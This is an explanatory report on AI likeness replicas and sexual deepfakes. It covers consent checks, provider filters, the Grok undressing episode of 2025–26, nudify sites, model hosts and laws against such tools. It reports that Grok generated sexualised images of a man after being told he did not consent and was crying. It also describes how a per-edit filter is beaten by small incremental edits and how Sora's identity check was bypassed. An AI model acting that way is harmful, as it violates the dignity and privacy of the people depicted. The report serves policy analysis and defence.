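The NO FAKES bill would hold the maker of a tool liable only if the tool was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. The maker of a general image editor would not have to ask anyone's permission.

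### Hard cases

Suppose that a law did require every tool to verify permission. It would have to deal with people who don't fit the form.

The tool must first check that the person giving permission is the person in the replica. The obvious way is to ask for a selfie video, which likeness tools are good at faking. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said in October 2025 that it had got past Sora's identity check within a day of launch, using fakes of well-known people made from public footage. The company had a commercial reason to publicise this, but the method is plausible. Asking for a government ID makes the check stronger, but it means collecting a passport photo from everybody who wants to animate their own face. It also shuts out some teenagers and poorer adults who don't have one.

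Group photographs are harder because one person uploads a picture that shows several. If five friends are in a holiday picture and each would agree to an animated version 80% of the time, all five would agree in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This assumes they decide independently, which friends seldom do, but an absent ex-partner might well say no. A tool could animate the people who agreed and blur the rest. Companies will be tempted to ask only the uploader, which would again reduce consent to a ticked box. OpenAI applied stricter rules to what users could make from images of children and young-looking people, and such rules seem sensible for any tool that can't reach everyone in the picture.

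Lookalikes and soundalikes can cause errors in consent checks. An identical twin can agree to a replica that people who know the family will mistake for the other twin. A singer who naturally sounds like a star has a right to clone her own voice, but a registry might refuse her because her voice is too close to the star's entry. It would probably be sensible to allow the clone once she proves who she is, with a ban on passing it off as the star. However, this would also give fraudsters a reason to hire soundalikes.

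People may also want to withdraw consent they have already given. Sora let users revoke access at any time, which suits an app where friends make jokes about each other. A film studio couldn't work on those terms, because an actor could hold up a finished film by withdrawing consent the week before its release. The NO FAKES bill lets existing uses continue after a licence ends, but it doesn't distinguish between a film star with a lawyer and a student who licensed her voice to an app for $50. A law could let people withdraw from cheap standard-form licences after a month, for example, while holding companies and represented performers to the terms they negotiated.

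The bill's rules could also let people give consent without noticing. A licence must be written and signed, but American law generally accepts electronic signatures, and a click can count as one. An app might therefore put a replica licence in its sign-up terms. The bill also requires a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, which should rule out the vaguest licences, though a court would have to settle that.

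Identity checks cannot detect pressure. An extra on a film set may feel that refusing a scan will cost her the next job, and a boyfriend may stand beside his girlfriend while she records a consent phrase. Both women would pass the check. Contract law has some remedies, such as California's requirement of a lawyer or a union for vague clauses, and the bill's requirement that a judge approve a minor's licence. Consumer apps have nothing comparable. The 2023 SAG-AFTRA agreement generally requires studios to give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, which leaves time to call an agent. An app could do something similar with little effort by waiting two days before it lets anyone else use a new replica, and sending the person a private message in the meantime with a button to cancel.

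## Can the makers of generators block replicas themselves?

Sora's consent settings couldn't protect Bryan Cranston, who had never enrolled, so his protection depended on OpenAI's filter, which failed. Filtering by the provider works only if the company that runs the generator can recognise a harmful replica and is willing to refuse it. The best-documented test of both conditions came in the winter of 2025–26, when users on X asked Grok to undress strangers.

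### Where a filter can sit

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, distinguishes what a company can do before release, such as choosing its training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, from what it can do once the tool is running. At that stage, the company can check requests and results and act against the accounts that send the requests.

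The text request is the easiest thing to check. A classifier, software trained on labelled examples, scores the wording, and the tool refuses if the score is too high. The classifier can detect a celebrity's name, a demand for nudity or an admission that the person hasn't agreed. But it can't identify the person in the attached photograph, which can determine whether the request is innocent. The same request to put someone in a swimsuit could come from a clothing company with a photo of a model it has hired or from a boy with a photo of a classmate.

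A user's admission that the person pictured hasn't consented is useless if the company doesn't act on it. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people without their consent after X's January restrictions, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). In an exchange that LexisNexis carries, a reporter told Grok that a shy colleague would hate to be shown in a bikini and definitely didn't consent. Grok produced the pictures anyway, and continued after the reporter wrote that the man was crying.

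A company can also check the uploaded photograph or voice sample. Software can estimate whether a photograph shows a real person or a child, and can compare the face with a list of celebrities. A private person is not on such a list, and nothing in the file shows whether she agreed. The company can still refuse to sexualise any uploaded photograph of a real person, since it does not need to know who the person is. Voices are harder to screen because a scammer and a podcaster may upload the same kind of recording and want the same kind of speech, so the company needs some proof of consent, such as the spoken statement that Descript requires.

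A check on the finished output catches nudity and sexual poses however the user worded the request, but it misses harm that doesn't look sexual. AI Forensics gives the example of a generated picture of a Muslim woman with her hijab removed, which a nudity classifier would allow. The classifier would also allow the teacher's diet-pill video, since a clothed woman talking about pills looks like any other advertisement.

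Companies can also restrict accounts by charging for the tool, verifying users or suspending people who keep asking for forbidden pictures. These measures don't prevent a first offence, and a suspended user may come back under another name.

Training data takes the longest to change. Leaving sexual images out of the training set should make a model worse at drawing them, and leaving out photographs of actors should make it worse at drawing those actors from their names alone. That doesn't protect the classmate, because the user supplies her photograph. Bad training data can also cause harm. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports a survivor's allegation that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok produced.

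Checks that treat each request separately can miss a harmful series of small edits. Suppose an output filter gives every picture an exposure score from 0 to 100 and blocks any edit that raises the score by more than 20 points. A user starts with a holiday photograph that scores 10 and makes four edits, each adding 15. Every edit passes, and the final picture scores 70. If the filter compared each result with the original photograph, it would block the second edit, which scores 30 points higher. A fixed ceiling of 50 would block the third edit, but it might also refuse ordinary beach photographs that nobody has sexualised. Comparing with the original seems better, although it works only while the company can still connect the current picture to the original.

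### Written rules on real people

Companies' rules differ in what they make the test of a forbidden replica.

| Service | Rule on real people | What the rule left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sora, closed in 2026 | No living public figures unless they had enrolled | Dead public figures, unless their estates objected |
| The Grok account on X, since 14 January 2026 | No real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | Fakes of clothed people, which only X's general rules cover |
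| xAI's terms for Grok | Users "own and are responsible for" the output | Whether the person shown agreed |

OpenAI's rule depended on identity. It suited actors, because a company can list them, but not a fifteen-year-old who isn't a public figure. X's rule depends on clothing, so it should protect her without anyone knowing her name, but it wouldn't stop a fake video of her saying something vile. xAI, which makes Grok, passes responsibility to users in its terms. AI Forensics points out that xAI also claims broad rights over users' data there, so the company keeps the commercial benefit while users take on the liability.

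A written rule is weak evidence of what a tool will do. X told the European Commission that its general rules also apply to AI-generated material, and it had a policy against non-consensual nudity long before January 2026. Yet it had ignored all 25 nudity reports that Li and colleagues filed in their experiment.

X's other safeguards targeted known images. AI Forensics notes that X's risk report to the Commission described blocking these through file matching, including with hashes from StopNCII, whereas the images Grok generated were all new.

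### Nine days in January

Grok's website added a "spicy mode" for adult content in August 2025, and X users increasingly asked the Grok account in public threads to undress people. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, posted a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days the Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the New York Times.

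AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests to Grok worked, and that 95% of the posts calling on it were replies to someone else's post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, counted 4.6 million images over 11 days starting on 29 December and took a random sample of 20,000. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of the 4.6 million is about 3 million images. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised.

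The estimates are closer than they look because the Times counted only women and the Center counted everyone. In its own sample from the last week of December, AI Forensics found that 53% of images showed people in minimal attire and that 81% of those people were women. Counting only women gives about 43%, close to the Times figure.

With a sample of 20,000, the Center's 65% has a margin of error of less than a percentage point, but its definition of a sexualised image matters far more. The definition covered sexual poses and any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center didn't look at the prompts, so its 3 million figure includes invented people and perhaps some users who asked for bikini pictures of themselves. Nobody knows how many of the images showed a real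 person who hadn't consented.

The Center's figure for children, about 23,000, is much less exact because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled images of children were still on X. Even when X had removed a post, the picture still opened at its direct address.

### What the limits changed

X imposed its first limit on 9 January, restricting image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop anyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that these measures were a response to the global backlash.

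Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. Apple and Google kept the app in their stores, although their policies forbid apps that generate such images, according to Engadget.

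AI Forensics has the only before-and-after figures from a single group. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% by 13–14 January. Most of the drop came before X announced the technical measures, which it may have switched on early. The subscription rule may also have caused much of the drop, since verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. Or people may have lost interest in making such images.

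The improvement on X didn't carry over to the rest of Grok. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation in June found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

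### Fifty thousand conversations after the limits

Fontana and colleagues measured what still got through on X. X had refused their request for research access to its data under the Digital Services Act, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the pictures were still retrievable for 50,041.

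An AI model that can read both text and images judged whether the user in each conversation had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and whether Grok had supplied it. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher then checked these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those, the share is 2.94%.

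The true share could be higher. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures may include some that X removed for breaking its rules, and if all of them were cases, the share would be 5.8%. The AI model may also have missed some cases. It missed very few when the researchers tested it on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, but the full data has about 18 unflagged conversations for every flagged one. If the model missed one case in every hundred unflagged conversations, that would add about 470 cases and bring the share to 4%.

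Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60% of the confirmed conversations and for a sexualised outfit in 54%. Most requests weren't blunt demands for nudity. Only 5% involved swapping clothes for swimwear, the example X had used when it announced its rule. Three-quarters combined two or more kinds of edit, which a filter checking one change at a time would handle badly. About four in five targets appeared to be women. The researchers estimated that 23% of targets were private individuals, but that figure is rough because their software identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

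The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended each user after their first case, 687 cases (45%) wouldn't have happened, assuming that X caught each case immediately and that nobody returned with a new account. By then X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, so it was processing these users' payments.

The study is also evidence of what a filter could do. X could have run a similar check on each conversation before Grok posted the picture. By the researchers' numbers, it would have refused about one harmless image request in 45 to stop the one request in 33 that was harmful. Running a large model on every image would cost money, and the three researchers who labelled the test sample sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. But the model was openly available and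 the group ran it on its own machines, so I find it hard to believe that X couldn't have done the same.

### Why 65% and 3% don't show a fall

It's tempting to conclude that sexualised images fell from 65% of Grok's output in January to 3% by March. The studies counted different things.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Images of anyone, real or invented, in a sexual pose or revealing clothing | 65% |
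| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user requested a sexualised image of a real person and got it | 3% |

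A generated picture of an imaginary woman in a bikini counts towards the 65% but not the 3%, while a picture of a real woman whose breasts a user has enlarged under ordinary clothes might count towards only the 3%. The Center counted images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, which may contain several images. The users also differed, because anyone could generate pictures in early January but only subscribers could in March.

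Fontana and colleagues warn that without comparable data from before the limits, they can't tell whether the abuse rose or fell. Applying their method to a sample of January's images would show which, provided enough of the posts survive. Their data also leave out requests that Grok refused, since they kept only conversations in which it made an image. A filter that blocked 99% of abusive requests and one that blocked 10% could both leave 3% of the resulting images abusive, if users made abusive requests more often in one case than in the other.

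Sexualised images on X probably did fall a lot. AI Forensics' figures suggest so, and Conger and colleagues report that the subscription rule alone sharply reduced the number of images. But even 3% would still be around 1,000 images a day if Grok went back to posting about 35,000 a day, as it did before Musk's bikini picture.

### What regulators have decided

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first to block Grok, on 12 January. France had opened an investigation ten days earlier, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. Private lawsuits against xAI are also under way. Clubic reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing.

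The most far-reaching decision so far came from an Amsterdam court, in a case brought by the Dutch organisation Offlimits. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), xAI argued at a March hearing that it couldn't stop all abuse of its tools and shouldn't pay for what malicious users did. xAI also pointed to the January limits, but a courtroom demonstration on 9 March showed that Grok could still undress people without their consent. Offlimits' director said the judges had rejected the safeguards as insufficient.

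On 26 March the court banned xAI and X from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as users can exploit it to make illegal images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Offlimits (2026), the winning side in the case, argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. X could try to work out who is Dutch, but switching the function off for everyone would be much simpler.

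xAI was right that no filter stops everything, and AI Forensics accepts this too. The question is what a company owes when some abuse is bound to get through. AI Forensics would have regulators look at which safeguards a company chose and how well they work. By that test xAI's defence was weak, since in January plain requests were enough and two months later a demonstration in court still succeeded. The Dutch order asks for more. It judges X by whether anyone can still make the images, which is a hard standard for any general image editor to meet.

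Britain has moved more slowly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and on 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. In February and March it audited Grok on X, using its own accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and dropped, for now, the part about protecting children from pornography. Ofcom has made no findings and hopes to publish another update before the end of the year.

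The European Union has a similar gap. The Digital Services Act covers X, but AI Forensics noted in January that it didn't cover Grok's own website and apps, so a crackdown on X could leave the same feature running there. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 and opened a formal investigation, which hadn't produced a decision by early December.

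The Commission could start with X's risk assessments. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their own services every year, but Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

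An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced the ones it had. That seems fair for X, which the Commission already has the power to fine. The case for the ban is stronger for services that the Digital Services Act doesn't reach, which included Grok's own website.

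## What can be done about tools whose makers do not cooperate?

X runs Grok on its own computers, so the Amsterdam court could order X to stop Grok from undressing people in images and threaten the company with a daily fine. Many likeness tools have no company in that position. An open-weight image model runs on the user's own computer, so no provider sees the request, the photograph or the result. Nudify sites do have operators, but they sell fake nudes and have no wish to block them.

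### Files trained on one person

An open-weight generator's training data may include thousands of pictures of a film star and none of a particular schoolteacher. To make the generator draw either of them reliably, users add a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file, trained on photographs of one person, that adjusts the main model. Anyone with the file can generate as many new pictures of that person as they like.

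Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models of this kind on Civitai, where hobbyists share image models, and Hugging Face, a general host for AI models. They worked from names, tags and descriptions, without generating any pictures.

By the end of 2024, Civitai users had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Users applied the tag loosely. More than a thousand of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one a man and two groups.

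The researchers then checked 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, by hand.

| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models checked | 10,191 | 5,158 |
| Models of identifiable people | 1,884 (18%) | 197 (4%) |
| Host's rule at the time | No sexual depictions of real people, but models of them were allowed | Nothing published without the consent of the people represented |

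The Civitai column contains only LoRAs, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, Hugging Face's stricter rule did not keep out 197 models, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent. About 96% of the people depicted across both sites were women.

Downloads are a poor guide to the number of fakes, since one person may use a file once and another may make ten thousand pictures with it. The count also leaves out files that nobody published. According to the tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues found, 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer can be enough to train a file. A teenager's Instagram account would supply the photographs. A boy who trained a file on her would have little reason to upload it, because hardly anyone else would want it, so the public count mostly covers files of famous people.

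The company that released the main model can do little about this afterwards. Even if it left sexual images out of the training data, users can train the model further on such images, and the company can't recall the copies people already have.

### Sites that sell fake nudes

Most people who want a fake nude don't need to learn any of this. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 websites that sold fakes in August 2024. Such sites could undress people in photographs and put them in sexual positions. Most were aimed explicitly at pictures of women. The sites took payment by credit card or cryptocurrency.

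The sites were also easy to copy. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the same team reported that most offered commissions of up to 50% for bringing in customers, and that some rented out their software so that others could open their own nudify sites. If a regulator closes a site that runs on rented software, the software keeps running, and a replacement needs little more than a new name.

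*The Ecosystem of Nonconsensual Intimate Deepfake Tools Online*, a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harm, covers 31 sites that together received almost 21 million visits in May 2025. The largest received almost 4 million, nearly a fifth of the total, and the smallest received 375. Closing the few largest sites would therefore affect many customers, at least until they found other sites. ISD also found that new versions quickly replaced tools that had gone, often taking advantage of the old names.

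Some of the trade also takes place on ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for sexual AI services on Fiverr, a site where freelancers sell their work. About 83% offered features that could be used to make deepfakes, and 88% broke Fiverr's rules. Some sellers offered to train custom sexual models.

### Forums where people learn

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied how people acquire the tools and skill. They collected 282,154 posts from a persistent 4chan thread about sexual fakes and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI images, all dated between 9 June and 21 November 2025. They labelled 400 of the 4chan posts by hand, then trained software to label the rest by what each post did, such as sharing a picture, asking for one or teaching someone. They examined only the text,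 not the images.

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.92 at spotting resources such as model files but only 0.68 at classifying the purpose of a post. Most of its errors were omissions, so the counts are probably too low.

Users of the 4chan thread posted 17,702 requests for fake pictures, and the researchers found a reply that met the request in only 62 cases. The true number is probably somewhat higher because the software missed some, but it is still far below the number of requests. Requests for celebrities outnumbered requests for private people by 32 to 1. On the 4chan request board that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, most targets seemed to be private people, so findings from one forum don't reliably apply to another.

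Users who wanted to learn did better. Three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that would let users make pictures themselves. Guides that users reposted with each new thread led to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women and no men.

Medeiros and colleagues argue that people who teach others to make fakes are a promising target for enforcement. These teachers wrote only 1.3% of the posts, but of the 71 named users who moved from other roles to posting fakes, 40 had previously dealt with a teacher. This evidence is suggestive at best. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the researchers could follow only 391 named users, and the figure does not measure how many people consulted a teacher and never made a fake.

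Reddit was used more for advertising. The researchers found 54 commercial nudify apps there, and 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one. Two-thirds of those posts and comments contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits when someone signed up. One of the 3,683 posts and comments contained the word "consent".

### When is the tool itself illegal?

Lawmakers can punish the person who makes or posts a fake, and many do. It is harder to outlaw the tool without also banning ordinary photo editors.

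The NO FAKES bill mainly targets tools "primarily designed" or marketed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. Its wording closely follows copyright law's ban on tools for breaking digital locks. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, similarly covers software "the primary purpose or function of which" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

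A LoRA trained on one actress fits the bill's test almost perfectly. A nudify site fits less well because it accepts a photograph of anybody and its owner had no specific person in mind, though a judge might interpret the wording broadly enough to cover it.

A general-purpose generator usually escapes a rule that depends on what a tool is primarily for. Fontana and colleagues confirmed that about 3% of the Grok conversations they examined produced a sexualised picture of a real person. xAI could argue that Grok is primarily for the other 97%, and it would probably win. The makers of open-weight models have an even easier defence. Hawkins and colleagues found that 29% of the Flux variants they checked were models of real people, but Flux's developer hadn't made them.

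The rule protects makers of photo editors, who would otherwise be liable for what their worst customers do. But "primarily" refers to proportions, so a popular product can pass the test and still be used to make more fake nudes than a dedicated site, because it has more users.

California targets businesses that help these tools operate, such as payment companies, which are usually identifiable and within the country even when the operator is anonymous and abroad. Under AB 621, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the creation and sharing of sexual deepfakes can be liable to the person shown. A company whose services keep a deepfake pornography site running is presumed liable if it keeps providing them for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does.

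Outright bans depend on what a tool does, whatever its purpose. Minnesota has the broadest. The European Union's amendment to its AI Act, which negotiators agreed in May 2026, covers systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent and systems whose makers haven't taken reasonable steps to prevent such images. Britain's government has promised to make it an offence to create or supply a nudification tool.

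| Law | What makes a tool unlawful | In force | A general image editor that can also undress people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill | Primarily designed, marketed or commercially useful only for unauthorised replicas of specific people | No | Lawful |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Primary purpose or function is unauthorised likenesses | 1 July 2024 | Lawful |
| California's AB 621 | Knowingly or recklessly helping sexual deepfakes | 1 January 2026 | Probably lawful |
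| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Lets a user create a realistic fake nude | 1 August 2026, but on hold for xAI | Unlawful |
| EU AI Act amendment | Made for sexual fakes, or lacks reasonable safeguards | Early December 2026 | Depends on its safeguards |
| British offence | Made or supplied for nudification | May not be in force yet | Probably lawful |

The bans in California, Minnesota, the EU and Britain cover only sexual images. A voice cloner that copies people without permission, or a tool for making fake endorsements, would have to be covered by a test like Tennessee's.

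### Minnesota's ban

In February 2026, three women told a committee of the Minnesota House that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual fakes of them. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account, and had done the same to more than 80 other women. She doesn't know where the pictures are, so she can't tell a host what to remove. Their testimony appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state's defence of the law that followed.

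That law, published as the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or program to "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture. Nudifying a picture of an identifiable person means showing an intimate part that the original didn't show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. The law also bans advertising such a service, which would cover the Reddit users who post referral links.

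The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. At the maximum, 100,000 unlawful edits could cost a company $50 billion. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

The law has no exception for consent, so an adult performer who wanted AI nudes of herself couldn't lawfully get them from a service it covers. But it exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill", defined as substantial artistic or technological skill in directing the output. That exemption protects Photoshop and might protect some of the do-it-yourself software that 4chan users prefer, although installing a program isn't the same as having artistic control over what it draws, and no court has settled the point. As exempt tools get easier to use, the law will become less effective unless judges stop treating those tools as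 difficult.

Only one legislator voted against the bill, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban was a content-based restriction on speech and covered far too much. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* lists some of xAI's examples, including shirtless men, people in swimwear and a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. These examples have some basis, because the law takes its definition of intimate parts from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the buttocks, groin, inner thigh and breast.

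Minnesota replied that any right to free speech belonged to Grok's users, not xAI. It also argued that xAI had challenged the whole law before anybody enforced it, and so had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweighed its constitutional ones. The state's strongest practical point was that xAI could adjust its tool.

xAI had in fact already done so. According to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, the company changed Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect, and the judge took those changes into account when he considered whether xAI needed emergency relief.

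Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July and a longer injunction on 4 September. He held that a company that truly feared irreparable harm wouldn't have waited nearly three months to sue, and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He didn't address whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's docket tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

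xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold during the appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was a single sentence with no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays this from CBS Minnesota). That appears to be the latest ruling. It suggests the judges saw something in xAI's case, but it doesn't reveal whether they were concerned about speech, the size of the penalties or something else.

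Minnesota may still be free to enforce its law against nudify sites, because xAI had asked the trial court only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI. If so, the pause matters less to victims than press reports suggest when they describe the whole law as blocked, though Minnesota would first have to find the sites' owners. The law worked quickly on xAI, which has a valuable product to protect, but an anonymous operator who collects cryptocurrency has much less to lose.

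Even a well-drafted ban on nudify tools is open to a First Amendment challenge in the United States. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026) points out that Minnesota's law has this weakness because it regulates access to software and doesn't directly target unlawful conduct. A legislature could reduce the risk by adding a consent exception, limiting the ban to nudity and sexual acts, and excusing companies that use reasonable safeguards, as the EU does. Excusing such companies would probably have suited xAI, which told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections." The company has also started suing users who it says evaded them.

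### Cutting off the services around the tool

A nudify site that ignores legislators still needs customers, a web address and some way to get paid. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the companies that supply them. It cites an audit in which searches for such tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to a nudify app within the first 20 results. It also cites reporting that found thousands of advertisements for these tools on Instagram. Medeiros and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

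How much a company can achieve by withdrawing its service depends on which kind of user it would affect.

| Service | What a nudify site loses | What a home user of open-weight models loses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firms | Card payments, though cryptocurrency remains | Nothing |
| Search, advertising and app stores | New customers | Very little |
| Domain registrars and web hosts | Its address, until it gets another | Nothing directly |
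| Model hosts | Convenient models to build on | Ready-made files of particular people |

Payment firms probably have the most power over nudify sites. Fake nudes are an impulse purchase for many buyers, and a schoolboy is much less likely to have cryptocurrency than access to a bank card. Advertising bans should also help, since a site with few repeat customers has to keep finding new ones. Domain registrars have less power, because a site can reopen at a new address and tell its users on Telegram or Reddit. Losing a critical service provider closed MrDeepfakes for good, but posting on comparable forums didn't fall.

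Some evidence suggests that money drives the promotion of nudify apps. The app that Reddit users mentioned most changed its terms in October 2025 and reserved the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then dropped sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues take this as a sign that action by providers can work. It's better evidence that providers can reduce advertising than that they can reduce fakes, because the app's owner was saving money, not protecting anyone, and some users moved to rival apps.

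These companies mostly act voluntarily, and many already forbid the material in their rules, as Fiverr does. California's presumption of liability after 30 days gives them a stronger reason to enforce those rules. In its letters to nudify companies, by contrast, the FTC asked for a removal process but did not challenge the business itself.

### What happened when Civitai changed its rules

Civitai's old policy stated that "everyone has the right to their own likeness" and banned sexual depictions of real people, but it applied the ban mainly to the pictures shown on the site. An uploader could therefore offer a model of an actress with a modest sample picture, and anyone who downloaded it could make any image of her at home, including sexual ones.

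On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its content rules, and in May it removed all models of real people. Payment companies had been pressuring it over its sexual content, so this is a fair test of what happens when an important host gives in to pressure.

Some of the material moved to another site. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for uses that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting copies separately. On 24 April, the day after Civitai's first change, a large number of these models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. About 12% of all the models in the study were still available through that archive after their original host had banned them. The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, so the companies storing them could still remove many.

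The study's total overstates the problem for real people. Most of the models were for sexual content of any kind, including drawings and invented characters, and only 935 were for the likenesses of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 such models on Civitai alone before the ban. The two studies searched in different ways, so the difference doesn't measure the ban's effect, but the ban probably explains some of it.

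Mentions of models and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed the sharing there. Their data begins on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare it with an earlier period, and a rise two months later could have other causes. A July post in the thread is better evidence of displacement. The user wrote that people had needed to make new celebrity LoRAs privately since the ban, and complained of being unable to find files for two particular women.

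The ban didn't stop people who could train their own model files, but it made creating fakes harder for those who relied on other people's. The second group is larger than the forum's expertise suggests, since few requests for fakes were fulfilled. Uploads to Civitai were also concentrated among a few users. One had posted 975 of the celebrity models, so removing a few accounts could have eliminated many of the models much earlier.

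Hawkins and colleagues would go further and have hosts require evidence of consent before accepting any model of a real person. An actress or a minor Instagram personality would then have a consent check before a model of her became available to strangers. The check wouldn't reach a model that a boy trains on a classmate and keeps on his own computer. A boy who isn't willing to learn how to make one will probably use a nudify site instead, where refusing his card payment is one of the few ways an outside company can still intervene.

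## What happens when people sue over a replica?

People who can't get a replica removed or blocked may still be able to sue whoever made or sold it. Few of these suits have reached a judgment. The most detailed American ruling so far came in a case about cloned voices. The defendant's bankruptcy then paused that case.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

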